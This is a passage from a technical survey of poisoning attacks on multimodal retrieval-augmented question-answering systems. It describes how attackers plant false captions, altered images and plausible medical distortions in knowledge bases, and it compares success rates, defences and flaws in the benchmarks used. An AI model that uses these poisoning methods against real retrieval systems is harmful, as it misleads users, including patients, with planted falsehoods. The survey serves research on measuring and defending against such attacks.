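| MultimodalQA, SigLIP | 15.2% | 86.5% | 91.6% | 73.3% |
| WebQA, CLIP | 66.1% | 89.1% | 64.5% | 52.4% |
| WebQA, FLAVA | 68.4% | 89.1% | 63.9% | 51.6% |
| WebQA, OpenCLIP | 78.5% | 94.1% | 66.7% | 54.7% |
| WebQA, SigLIP | 15.7% | 11.4% | 25.4% | 24.2% |

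The paper's headline success rate of 91% on MultimodalQA comes from SigLIP, which found the right entry for only 15.2% of questions before the attack, so the false captions rarely had to outrank a correct one. With the three retrievers that worked properly, the attack succeeded on between 36.6% and 53.0% of questions. This is close to the 56% that Ha and colleagues reached by planting pictures and text together, although the two teams may have counted successes differently. The 66% for WebQA is more representative because it comes from OpenCLIP, the best retriever on that dataset.

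The counting rule probably inflates all of these rates. Edemacu and Shokri count a success whenever the model's answer appears in the planted caption, whether or not the system retrieved the caption. With SigLIP on WebQA, the retriever returned the false caption for 11.4% of questions, but the success rate with BLIP-2 was 25.4%, so the attack apparently did not cause more than half of those successes. A short answer such as a colour could easily appear in the caption by chance.

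The fall in accuracy does not have this problem, and it was large. With CLIP and LLaVA, accuracy dropped from 59.6% to 41.3% on MultimodalQA and from 38.3% to 7.9% on WebQA. After the attack on WebQA, CLIP still retrieved a correct entry for 52.8% of questions, but it retrieved the false caption for 89.1%. The generator must therefore have received both for at least 41.9% of questions. Even if every correct answer came from that group, the generator was wrong on most of it. Some of those answers would have been wrong without an attack, but retrieving a true entry along with the false one clearly gave little protection.

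Edemacu and Shokri did not test their attack on Encyclopedic-VQA or InfoSeek. The attack would probably transfer best to systems that compare the user's photograph or question with article text.

### Questions the attacker never sees

An attacker who knows nothing about future questions can still study the knowledge base and guess that people will ask about similar things. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tests this approach with an attack called M3Att. M3Att targets systems that answer questions about medical images such as X-rays. Like EchoSight, these systems find entries by comparing the user's image with stored ones.

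The attacker has a sample of images like those in the knowledge base. As in the attack by Yu and colleagues, the attacker groups similar images and uses the centre of each group to represent future queries. The researchers used 40 groups and planted one altered image near each centre. These 40 entries made up less than 1% of the knowledge base in every test.

Medical images of the same type, such as chest X-rays, look much alike, so their embeddings form tight groups. A planted entry at the centre is close to every possible query, but so are many genuine X-rays, and a few planted entries can't displace them all. The example of the five visitors shows this difficulty on a small scale.

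The false text is also hard to write, because it has to make sense for a patient the attacker knows nothing about. The researchers found that models often correct or reject plain medical errors, so they planted texts that distort matters of judgment, such as how serious a finding is, and make a wrong conclusion look like one a doctor might reasonably reach.

The effect on accuracy was uneven. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on true-or-false questions from two collections of chest X-rays. The clean figures are averages over retrievers, while the poisoned ones are for CLIP.

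| Condition | IU-XRay | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| No lookup | 67.4% | 24.0% |
| Clean knowledge base | 89.6% | 37.8% |
| Poisoned by M3Att | 77.9% | 36.8% |

Poisoning lowered accuracy by about 12 points on IU-XRay and one point on MIMIC-CXR, and GPT-4o still did better with the poisoned knowledge base than with none. These losses are far smaller than those in attacks where the attacker knows the question, though a clinic would struggle to accept 12 more wrong answers in every hundred. The study used five medical datasets and no encyclopedic ones. An encyclopedia's pictures are much more varied than a collection of chest X-rays, so 40 planted entries would probably resemble only a small share of the things people photograph.

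## Why do models accept retrieved evidence against what they know and see?

A planted entry can reach the generator and still fail, because the generator also has parametric knowledge in its weights and may have true entries and the user's photograph. When these sources support different answers, researchers call it a knowledge conflict. *CC-VQA* (2026) points out that ordinary search errors can produce these conflicts even without an attacker.

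No fixed order of priority among retrieved entries, parametric knowledge and the image resolves every conflict. A generator that always followed the retrieved entries would repeat any falsehood planted in them. If it always followed its parametric knowledge, retrieval would be pointless, and if it used only what a photograph of Dominus Flevit shows, it could not name the building's architect. Developers usually build the system to defer to what it retrieves, which helps when the sources are clean.

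### How much weight each source deserves

Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, compared models with an ideal observer, a hypothetical reasoner that combines independent pieces of evidence by Bayes' rule. Suppose an image I supports answer a and a text T supports answer b. The ideal observer adds up three terms:

$$\ln\frac{P(b\mid I,T)}{P(a\mid I,T)}=\ln\frac{P(b)}{P(a)}+\ln\frac{P(I\mid b)}{P(I\mid a)}+\ln\frac{P(T\mid b)}{P(T\mid a)}$$

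The first term on the right is the reasoner's leaning before it has the image or the text, including the effect of anything it already knows. The other two terms are the evidence from the image and from the text.

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying odds. Suppose the reasoner has no prior leaning, a sharp photograph of a bus favours red over orange by 20 to 1, and the text favours orange by 5 to 1. The combined odds are 4 to 1 for red. If the photograph is blurred and favours red by only 2 to 1, the combined odds are 5 to 2 for orange, so it is sensible to follow the text.

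The photograph of the church gives no evidence about who designed it, so the image term is zero. Only prior knowledge could outweigh the false text, and a model may have almost none about a small church. Even an ideal observer would then repeat the wrong name unless it had reason to doubt the source. The text term depends on how reliable the text is, and an attacker writes it to look reliable.

Basavaraj and Chandel tested four open models on 2,000 questions about everyday photographs, such as the colour of a bus. They measured how far each source alone moved the model's answer, then estimated the weight the model gave each source when it had both. The ideal observer gives both a weight of 1. The last column covers questions the model answered correctly when it had the image and a true document.

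| Model | Weight on image | Weight on text | Correct answers abandoned for the false document's |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 0.90 | 0.61 | 34.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 47.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.63 | 0.78 | 62.3% |
| LLaVA-Interleave-0.5B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 71.4% |

Even InternVL3, which gave the image more weight than the text, abandoned about a third of its correct answers. Some of these errors seem to come from a preference for a particular answer rather than trust in the text. When the roles were swapped, so that an image of A with a text about B became an image of B with a text about A, the model gave the same answer both times in 28% to 41% of pairs.

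One simple rule is to use the answer from the image alone whenever adding documents changes the answer. With false documents, this raised InternVL3's accuracy from 54% to 73%, but with true documents and badly blurred photographs, it cut accuracy from 97% to about 44%. More elaborate methods, such as *CoRe-MMRAG* (2025), which compares an answer from the model's parametric knowledge with one from the retrieved entries, also depend on judging which answer is more credible.

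### When the retrieved picture is false

In Vis-Poison, the attack by Liang and colleagues, the user types a question and the system answers it from a retrieved image. The user supplies no photograph, so the conflict is between the retrieved image and the model's parametric knowledge.

The attacker takes a genuine picture that answers the question and changes the relevant detail. In one example, an altered copy of Rembrandt's self-portrait as Saint Paul shows him with a sword instead of a book. The rest of the picture stays much the same, so the retriever still matches it to the question. Automatic captions tend to describe the whole scene and leave out the altered detail, which also helps the picture get past some filters.

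The attack's end-to-end success rate was 40% to 65% across six generators, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. This rate includes cases in which retrieval failed. When the generators received the false picture directly, they gave the target answer 69.8% of the time on average. Altered colours worked best, at 86.9%, compared with 53.9% for altered layouts.

Such a success may reflect ignorance or overridden knowledge. Liang and colleagues separate the two with an override rate, which counts only questions that the generator answered correctly without a picture:

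$$\text{override rate}=P(\text{target answer with the false picture}\mid\text{correct answer with no picture})$$

The average was 62.4%. The table gives the rate for each generator, next to the success rate on questions the generator got wrong without a picture. The last column is calculated from the paper's overall rates.

| Generator | Correct with no picture | Target answer where it had been correct | Target answer where it had been wrong |
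|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.8% | 64.9% | 77% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 54.0% | 62.4% | 75% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 50.9% | 61.8% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.1% | 60.7% | 78% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45.0% | 65.1% | 80% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.3% | 59.6% | 75% |

Knowing the answer therefore helped by only about 15 points. The paper also divides its questions into easy ones, which two other models answered correctly unaided, and hard ones, which both got wrong. The false picture succeeded on 63.3% of the easy questions and 76.4% of the hard ones. The 63.3% is close to the override rate but measures something slightly different, because the six generators could answer only 78.1% of the easy questions without a picture.

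The override rate has two limitations. One correct answer is weak evidence of knowledge when a question has only two plausible answers, such as whether a bird's tail is longer or shorter than its body. More importantly, the generator had instructions to answer based on the retrieved image, so a model that reported what the false picture showed was following them. Developers do write instructions like this, so the danger is real, but the test didn't measure how often a model would give the false answer if instructed to check the picture against its own knowledge.

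The same deference is useful when the picture is genuine. Average accuracy rose from 49.3% with no picture to 83.6% with a true one.

On 180 questions for which the false picture ranked first, Liang and colleagues gave the generators the top three pictures instead of only the top one, and the attack's success rate fell from 70.6% to 63.1%. The other two pictures came from a collection of general photographs, so they would rarely have shown the true answer. A genuine picture of the same subject might have helped more.

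### When false text contradicts a clear picture

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026; not the PoisonedEye team) tested the opposite case in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, pairing genuine pictures with false text. They started with 2,000 multiple-choice questions about photographs and kept the 920 that all 11 of their models answered correctly. For each question, they used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write messages supporting the wrong option that the models had found most plausible, in four styles: plain insistence, argument, claimed expertise and emotional language. The resulting dataset is called ConText-VQA.

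After one message, average accuracy fell from 100% to 51.7%. The table gives accuracy after that message for six of the models.

| Model | Average | Argument | Insistence | Emotional language | Claimed expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.6% | 90.7% | 62.3% | 91.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% | 79.6% | 26.4% | 87.4% | 86.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.4% | 42.6% | 81.8% | 73.9% | 59.1% |
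| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30.3% | 19.2% | 20.8% | 55.6% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.4% | 10.5% | 59.3% | 23.3% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.3% | 14.0% | 16.9% | 17.5% | 16.7% |

The researchers continued for up to four rounds, but the first message did most of the damage.

The 48-point drop may not carry over to retrieved text, because these messages came from the user in a conversation rather than from a knowledge base. GPT-4o kept about 80% of its correct answers against a detailed argument but only 26% when the user simply insisted, which looks more like deferring to the user than weighing evidence.

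Le, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpful Text Hurts*, tested models on four datasets, varying the text supplied as background information while keeping the image, question and answer options fixed. The most harmful kind of text fitted the question, contradicted the image and supported one particular wrong option without naming it, lowering accuracy by up to 53.1%. Text that contradicted the image without favouring any option usually did much less harm, as did text on another subject. A planted entry with a target answer is much like the most harmful kind, since the attacker writes it to fit the question and support one false answer.

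### When the photograph only identifies the subject

In ConText-VQA, the picture itself shows that the text is wrong, but a picture of Dominus Flevit can only help the model recognise the church and recall what it learned about it in training.

Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, tested this situation with false statements about buildings, artworks and famous people. They gave each model a false text and then asked about its subject, either by name or with a picture. They used only questions for which the model could identify the subject and answer correctly without the false text. The table shows how often each model kept its own answer for two kinds of question about buildings.

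| Model | Country, building named | Country, building pictured | Architect, building named | Architect, building pictured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.2% | 83.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3.6% | 2.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 88.8% | 98.9% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 91.1% | 98.3% | 13.2% | 47.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.8% | 34.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 80.9% | 83.4% | 0% | 7.3% |
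| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 35.2% | 55.5% | 0% | 0% |

Most models kept their own answer more often when given a picture of the building than when given its name. When asked about the architect, however, four of the seven models never kept their answer, although they had given the right one before. Some of the architect figures are based on few questions, but they suggest that models accept a false architect more readily than a false country, perhaps because a wrong architect sounds more plausible.

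Paraselli and colleagues attribute the difference between names and pictures to the order in which a model processes its input. A model passes its input through a stack of layers, and the early and middle ones recall facts about a subject. When the subject appears by name, the model connects it with the false statement early and suppresses this recall. The model needs more layers to recognise a subject from a picture, so the suppression comes too late to block the remembered fact.

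Researchers tested this by feeding each model's later, more fully processed version of the picture back into its first layer. The models then gave up their own answers nearly as often as they did with names. Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably close the gap.

If this also holds in full retrieval systems, a generator given the subject's name instead of the photograph would be more likely to repeat a false passage. The study used prepared texts without a retriever, so it did not test this.

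The form of the evidence can change a model's answer even when the words are identical. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) gave 13 models passages that contradicted their parametric knowledge, either as text or as a picture of the same text. On one dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the picture version 2.5 times as often as the text version, and GPT-5.4 about 1.4 times as often. The LLaVA models followed the text version more often.

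When two passages, one shown as text and the other as a picture, supported different false answers, seven of the 13 models tended to follow whichever came last. Telling GPT-5.4 to consider both forms made it favour the picture more strongly. These models' answers therefore depended on the format or order of the evidence, not only on its content.

### How retrieved text draws attention from the picture

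Another explanation is that retrieved text draws the model's attention away from the image. Attention is the mechanism that sets how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. At each step, the model spreads weights that add up to 1 over the image, the question and any retrieved text. *When RAG Hurts* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, ICML 2026) found that adding relevant text lowered the image's share of attention by 12.1% to 41.1%, depending on the model. Some of the attention that remained on the image also moved from the part that mattered to the background. The paper calls this attention distraction.

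Some drop in the image's share of attention is unavoidable when retrieved text is added, because the attention weights are spread over more material. A stronger sign of harm is that models answered some questions correctly without the text but got them wrong when given relevant text.

Zhao and colleagues' remedy, MAD-RAG, requires no training. It puts the question into the input twice, once directly after the image and once after the retrieved text. The first copy can draw only on what comes before it, so the text cannot distract it. At each layer, MAD-RAG then mixes the attention outputs O of the two copies:

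$$\hat{O}=\alpha\,O(\text{question after image})+(1-\alpha)\,O(\text{question after text}),\qquad \alpha=0.5$$

The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on Encyclopedic-VQA, InfoSeek and OK-VQA, an older dataset that needs less specialised knowledge. The last column gives MAD-RAG's accuracy on questions the model answered correctly without text but incorrectly with it.

| Dataset | No lookup | Ordinary lookup | MAD-RAG | Lost answers recovered |
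|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA | 61.7% | 65.5% | 70.2% | 74.68% |
| Encyclopedic-VQA | 17.6% | 53.9% | 63.1% | 70.18% |
| InfoSeek | 8.0% | 44.0% | 50.2% | 44.44% |

The recovery rates affect overall accuracy less than their size suggests because they cover few questions. LLaVA answered 8% of the 4,708 InfoSeek questions correctly without retrieval, so retrieved text can have turned at most about 377 correct answers into wrong ones.

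It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from restoring attention. On OK-VQA, repeating the question without mixing the outputs accounted for 4.2 points of LLaVA's 4.8-point gain, but almost all of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's gain of about one point came from the mixing. An earlier method, ALFAR, is based on the opposite diagnosis, that models attend too little to the retrieved text. On InfoSeek it lowered LLaVA's accuracy by 5.3 points but raised Qwen's by 2.4, close to MAD-RAG's 2.7, so different models may need opposite corrections.

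Zhao and colleagues showed this with ordinary passages, mostly chosen in advance for their relevance, and did not test planted text. MAD-RAG might help when the photograph contradicts a false passage, such as one about the colour of a bus. It would probably help less with a false passage about the architect of Dominus Flevit, since the photograph doesn't show the answer and the method is meant to preserve what the model learns from the text. Basavaraj and Chandel compared true and false documents that differed only in the claimed answer. In three of their four models, attention to the image rose slightly when the document was false, so falsehood itself doesn't seem to cause the distraction.

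### Do stronger models resist better?

The best support for this claim comes from ConText-VQA. Within each model family, larger models resisted a persuasive user better. For InternVL-3, average accuracy after one message was 42.1% with one billion parameters, 61.3% with two billion and 64.7% with eight billion. But across families, accuracy on ordinary questions predicted resistance poorly. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o answered almost the same share of the original 2,000 questions correctly, 86.9% and 86.4%. After four rounds of persuasion, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 22.0% of its correct answers and GPT-4o kept 66.5%.

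The other studies give less support. Le and colleagues found that larger models often lost as much accuracy to misleading text as smaller ones, and sometimes more. In tests by Paraselli and colleagues, Gemma-3-12B kept its own answer about a pictured building's country 83.0% of the time, while the larger Gemma-3-27B did so only 2.9% of the time. Among the Qwen models, the middle-sized one resisted best. Basavaraj and Chandel tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, a much newer model, on 500 of their questions. It abandoned 34.1% of its correct answers when given a false document, about the same share as the small InternVL3.

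In Vis-Poison, GPT-5.4 answered the most questions without a picture but had the second-highest override rate of the six models. Llama 4 Maverick answered the fewest and had the lowest override rate. The differences between override rates are small, but they do not suggest that models with more knowledge are better at retaining it when retrieved evidence contradicts it.

These studies do not cover the strongest models of late 2026. Zhang and colleagues also turned off the models' extended reasoning, which might have helped them detect a contradiction. A newer model could do better, especially if its developers trained it to check whether its sources are reliable.

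More knowledge alone would not be enough to prevent these attacks. If a model could answer every Vis-Poison question unaided but still accepted the false picture at the average override rate, the attack would succeed 62.4% of the time instead of 69.8%. On questions the model can't answer unaided, it has no correct answer to compare with the false one.

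## How far can the published clean and poisoned scores be trusted?

Many of the reported attack success rates come from 200 questions or fewer, and some samples favour questions that the system already answered well. The benchmarks that supply the questions also have faults. The attacks clearly work, but these problems limit how far a published percentage applies to all of InfoSeek or Encyclopedic-VQA and make small differences between papers hard to interpret.

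### Fifty questions

In *Poisoned-MRAG*, planting the user's own photograph with a false text gave an ASR of 98% against GPT-4o on InfoSeek, which is 49 successes in 50 questions. A different 50 questions might have given a different figure. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range from a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. For s successes in n questions, with p = s/n and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

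$$\frac{p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For a score of 49 out of 50, the 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from 0.895 to 0.996. The simpler textbook formula gives an upper limit of 1.02, which is impossible for a proportion.

A sample of 50 questions is enough to rule out a true success rate as low as 75%, which would produce 49 or more successes only about once in 100,000 tries. But it can't distinguish a true rate of 98% from one of 92%. Averaging over the paper's eight models helps less than it seems to, because all eight answered the same 50 questions with the same planted entries. Treating their 400 answers as independent would give an interval of 96% to 99%, which is too narrow.

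| Questions | Interval if half the attacks succeed | Interval if 98% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37% to 63% | 90% to 100% |
| 100 | 40% to 60% | 93% to 99% |
| 200 | 43% to 57% | 95% to 99% |
| 5,750 (all of the Encyclopedic-VQA test set) | 49% to 51% | 97.6% to 98.3% |

These intervals assume a random sample, and the 50 InfoSeek questions almost certainly aren't one. Before the attack, the retriever found the right entry for all of them, compared with 48.9% of InfoSeek questions in the tests by Wei and colleagues. At that rate, the chance of 50 hits in 50 random questions is about 3 in 10 quadrillion (0.489⁵⁰). Unless the two papers count a hit very differently, whoever chose the 50 questions selected them for successful retrieval or for something closely tied to it. The interval of 90% to 100% therefore applies only to such questions.

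Scores on full benchmarks are much lower. Kim and colleagues found that CLIP's first five results included the right InfoSeek entry 70.5% of the time with a knowledge base of 1,700 entries, 36.1% with 100,000 and 14.8% with two million. Even with the smallest knowledge base, their best system scored 22.9% on the whole validation set, compared with an average clean accuracy of 94% in *Poisoned-MRAG*.

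A smaller test in *Poisoned-MRAG*, on 20 of the InfoSeek questions, suggests how much the 94% depends on the retriever. Clean accuracy was 95% when the system searched with the photograph and question together, 60% when it searched with each separately and merged the results, and 35% when it searched with the photograph alone. The last figure is close to EchoSight's score on InfoSeek.

The paper concludes that merging preserves accuracy better than searching by photograph. That may well be true, but the difference is only 12 correct answers against seven. In the case most favourable to the claim, the system also answered those seven questions correctly with merging, so the methods differed on five questions, all in favour of merging. Even then, if the methods were equally accurate, all five differences would favour the same method 6.25% of the time by chance.

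### One attack, two success rates

In *DSPrompt*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested a defence against the disguised version of the same attack, in which the planted picture fits the false text. *Poisoned-MRAG* reports an average ASR of 90% for this version on InfoSeek, but Liu and colleagues got 60% without any defence.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the 60% ASR and the original paper's results. Each test used 50 questions, which gives the 60% figure a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 72%. The least affected of the eight models in the original paper had an ASR of 86%, with an interval of 74% to 93%. However, the two tests differed in several other ways.

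| | Original test | Later test |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever | A CLIP model trained to search with pictures and text together | OpenCLIP, without that training |
| Generator | Eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | LLaVA-1.6 or Qwen-VL (the paper does not specify which for this result) |
| What the generator reads | Three entries, with pictures and text | Text only, cut to 300 characters per entry |
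| Permitted change to the planted picture | Full | Half |
| Marking | GPT-4o judges whether the answer matches the target | Comparison with the target answer |
| Knowledge base | 481,782 entries | The same by the paper's account, with no size given |
| Average ASR | 90% | 60% |

The smaller change to the picture probably explains little of the gap. When *Poisoned-MRAG* halved the size of the change, the ASR against Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell only from 94% to 88%. In the later test, the retriever ranked a planted entry first for every question, so a failure to find one doesn't explain the gap either. Most of it therefore seems to come from what else the generator read, how it answered or how the researchers marked the answer.

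The 300-character limit is a plausible cause. The original attack prompts for descriptions of about 100 words and puts the question before each one, so the limit would remove more than half of a typical planted text, sometimes including the false answer. Liu and colleagues also tell the generator to reply "insufficient context" if no document is relevant, which gives it an alternative to the target answer. Neither paper tests these explanations.

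The retrieval figures look alike but aren't directly comparable. Liu and colleagues report a poison retrieval rate of 100%, while the 97% in *Poisoned-MRAG* appears to be precision, the share of the three retrieval places that planted entries fill. That figure fell to 33%, or one place in three, when a filter for duplicate images left one copied photograph per question. The 100% in Liu and colleagues' later test is therefore compatible with true entries in second and third place, where they could have helped the generator.

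Clean scores can also be hard to compare across papers. Kim and colleagues gave BLIP-2 the right InfoSeek entry for every question, but only the article's summary, which often won't contain a detail such as a building's height. BLIP-2 answered 36.3% correctly. Compagnoni and colleagues gave their system the right page and reported 59.7%. The two "perfect retrieval" scores therefore measure different tasks as well as different models.

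### Faults in the benchmarks

In *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks*, Ma, Rayeed and colleagues (2026) used language models to audit both datasets, then had people check a sample of the repaired questions. The audit found three kinds of fault.

Some answers aren't in the knowledge base. InfoSeek's answers come from Wikidata, but systems look them up in Wikipedia articles, and the two don't always agree. For example, the dataset gives the elevation of the Wright Brothers National Memorial as 10 feet, a figure missing from the article. A first pass found unsupported answers for about 22% of InfoSeek questions and 1% of Encyclopedic-VQA questions. InfoSeek questions were then removed if two models both judged the answer unsupported, or if the answer couldn't be corrected from the article. This left 58,285 of 71,335 questions, or 81.7%. In a manual check of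 100 removed questions, model accuracy was zero.

This fault can make an attack look more effective than it is. If the article doesn't contain the true answer, no passage in it contradicts a planted entry. A random sample of 50 InfoSeek questions would include about nine of the kind the audit removed. An attack that succeeded on all nine would show little about whether false entries can override true ones.

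According to Ma and colleagues, 59% of the questions in Encyclopedic-VQA and 47% of those in InfoSeek are also too vague to have a single answer. For example, "How big can this plant become?" could refer to height or width. For a question about an animal's mating period, the dataset's answer is "Spring", although the article also mentions late April to June. A system that answers "May" would be marked wrong. An attack test could even use "May" as the target answer, and researchers would then count a reasonable reply as a successful attack.

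The third fault is that most photographs show one obvious subject. Ma and colleagues placed a second picture beside the first, such as another lake beside the one in question, and added "on the right" to the question where necessary. The right article had ranked first for 43.1% of InfoSeek questions, but this fell to 14.7% when the second picture showed a similar subject and 20.4% when it showed a different kind of subject. The layout caused part of that fall, since a blank panel beside the photograph also lowered the figure to 26.2%. Nobody has repeated the poisoning tests on such pictures. Clutter might weaken a photograph's match with a planted picture, but it would also weaken its match with the genuine one.

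Encyclopedic-VQA is also gradually losing images, because it links to them by web address and some links have expired. Kim and colleagues had to drop 38 test questions for this reason. These make up 0.7% of the test set, so dropping them can change a score by less than one percentage point. The problem will grow as more links expire, especially if teams don't publish which questions they left out.

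### What the repairs changed

Ma and colleagues corrected answers that contradicted the article and reworded vague questions with as few changes as possible. Two annotators then answered a sample of the repaired questions using only the correct evidence, averaging 92.9% on 475 Encyclopedic-VQA questions and 91.5% on 200 InfoSeek questions. Most of the repaired questions are therefore answerable, but the annotators didn't answer the original versions, so these figures don't measure how much the repairs helped people.

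The researchers compared the systems' scores on the same 4,750 Encyclopedic-VQA questions and 1,924 InfoSeek questions before and after repair. They had already removed the unsupported questions from the InfoSeek set, so the comparison doesn't include the effect of removing them.

| System | InfoSeek, original | InfoSeek, repaired | Encyclopedic-VQA, original | Encyclopedic-VQA, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
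| Wiki-PRF | 44.9% | 43.6% | 31.9% | 33.1% |
| ReflectiVA | 37.3% | 38.1% | 36.8% | 36.6% |
| IBA | 34.5% | 42.4% | 41.9% | 42.7% |
| EchoSight | 30.9% | 37.2% | 40.4% | 40.9% |
| CoMeM | 24.3% | 23.5% | 14.1% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, no lookup system | 21.4% | 28.3% | 21.9% | 21.9% |

On InfoSeek, IBA moved above ReflectiVA in the ranking and nearly matched Wiki-PRF. Qwen2.5-VL moved above CoMeM, a lookup system built on a Qwen model. The ranking on Encyclopedic-VQA did not change.

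If the scores came from separate samples, ReflectiVA's original lead over IBA would be 2.8 points, give or take 3.0, so sampling error could also explain it. IBA's later lead of 4.3 points, give or take 3.1, is better supported. IBA gained the most, and it is an earlier system by three of the audit's five authors. That doesn't make the result wrong, and EchoSight gained 6.3 points too, but another team should repeat the comparison.

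Most of the improvement came from clearer questions. Ma and colleagues looked at InfoSeek questions for which EchoSight had already chosen a passage from the right article. EchoSight's accuracy rose from 60.1% to 75.1% where they changed only the question, but barely changed where they revised only the answer (44.2% to 44.3%), although that group had just 70 questions. A rewording such as "Which season during the year is the mating period?" specifies the form of the answer, which helps considerably when InfoSeek requires exact wording.

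### A better test from text-only systems

A study of text-only systems used a more careful design. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), a different team from the earlier Zhangs, compared 13 attacks under shared conditions in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. All attacks with the same type of goal used the same 100 questions per dataset, and one model judged all the answers. The researchers also dropped questions where the clean system already gave the target answer, so an ordinary mistake was less likely to count as a successful attack.

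Under these conditions, Zou and colleagues' black-box attack succeeded on 62% of Natural Questions items, compared with 97% in their own paper. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to different language models. Differences in marking probably explain only a small part of it, because checking the original answers by hand had changed the success rate by no more than five points. Two other attacks, BadRAG and Phantom, also fell short of their published results.

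The most useful part of the benchmark is the test in which the researchers added true texts. For each question, they had a model write five or 30 passages supporting the correct answer, then put the question at the start of each passage. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for three attacks on Natural Questions.

| Attack | Original knowledge base | Five true texts added | 30 true texts added |
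|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, black-box | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| Planted instruction, black-box | 94% | 16% | 8% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% | 50% | 20% |

The planted instruction was the most successful of the three attacks on the original knowledge base but fell well behind CorruptRAG-AK when the knowledge base changed, so testing only on the original would have given a misleading ranking. The benchmark's own team designed CorruptRAG-AK to make each planted text as effective as possible.

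These expanded knowledge bases make defense easier than a real encyclopedia would. The added passages begin with the exact question, which few real articles do and which attackers do to get false texts retrieved. A real encyclopedia may also have only one article on a little-known church, and that article may name the architect only once. Still, the drop in ASR shows that it depends heavily on how much true material competes with the false entry, and most studies of poisoned images and text don't vary that amount.

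The benchmark uses 100 questions, so a rate near 50% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Zhang and colleagues ran each test five times and did not report the variance because it was small. But that variance measures only how much the system's answers fluctuate when the same questions are repeated, not how much the result would change with different questions.

### A protocol for the next tests

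A test on Encyclopedic-VQA or InfoSeek should start with a random sample of the whole evaluation set, including questions on which clean retrieval fails. About 1,100 questions are enough to estimate any rate to within three percentage points. Researchers can still report the questions with successful clean retrieval separately, since those best show whether a false entry can displace a true one. They should publish the question IDs, the size of the knowledge base and the list of missing images. They should also use the repaired questions alongside the originals, and check that each target answer is false according to the article and outside the marking tolerance.

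The clean and poisoned runs need the same questions, models, prompts and marking. This makes the comparison fairer and the estimate more precise. If b questions go from right to wrong and c go from wrong to right, the fall in accuracy over n questions has an approximate 95% interval of

$$\frac{b-c}{n}\pm1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{\,b+c-(b-c)^2/n\,}}{n}$$

In the earlier example of 200 questions, accuracy fell from 60% to 35% because 50 answers went from right to wrong (b = 50) and none went from wrong to right (c = 0). The paired interval for the drop is 25 ± 6.0 points. Two separate samples of 200 questions with the same scores would give a wider interval of 25 ± 9.5 points.

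A third run without retrieval would identify the questions that the model can answer from parametric knowledge. Researchers should count separately how often the poisoned system gives the target answer to these questions, as Liang and colleagues did for altered images. Qwen2.5-VL answered 21.9% of the audited Encyclopedic-VQA questions correctly. At that rate, a sample of 200 would contain about 44 such questions, leaving an uncertainty of up to 15 percentage points either way. A sample of 1,000 would reduce that to about seven. Varying the number of true entries that the generator reads with the false one would show how much each true entry helps.

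Tests of a defence also need an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs new entries to get past it. Liu and colleagues partly met this requirement by using, for one attack, a stronger version that its inventors had designed to evade an older defence, RoCLIP. But they used the original papers' settings for their test attacks, so those attackers did not adapt to the new defence. A low ASR against such entries shows that the defence stops existing attacks. To estimate how long that protection would last, researchers would have to let the attacker try again with access to the defended retriever, and report the resulting ASR with its interval.

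## Can poisoned entries be kept out of the search results?

An operator can try to stop a false entry when someone adds it to the knowledge base, when the retriever encodes it, or after the search returns it but before the generator reads it. Most simple filters that researchers have tried on poisoned images and text either fail or stop one version of an attack and miss another. DSPrompt, which adds a small trained part to the retriever, does much better, but its developers tested it only against attacks that were not designed to get past it.

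### Rewording the question

Many attackers copy the expected question into the planted text to raise its retrieval score. An obvious defence is to have a language model reword the user's question before the search, and three of the attack papers test this.

| Attack | Dataset | ASR, original question | ASR, reworded question |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Poisoned-MRAG*, copied photograph | InfoSeek | 98% | 95% |
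| *Poisoned-MRAG*, altered picture | InfoSeek | 94% | 74% |
| *Poisoned-MRAG*, altered picture | OVEN | 88% | 87% |
| Yu and colleagues | Encyclopedic-VQA | 87% | 83% |
| Yu and colleagues | InfoSeek | 83% | 85% |
| Edemacu and Shokri, CLIP and BLIP-2 | MultimodalQA | 50.0% | 48.5% |
| Edemacu and Shokri, CLIP and BLIP-2 | WebQA | 64.5% | 60.3% |

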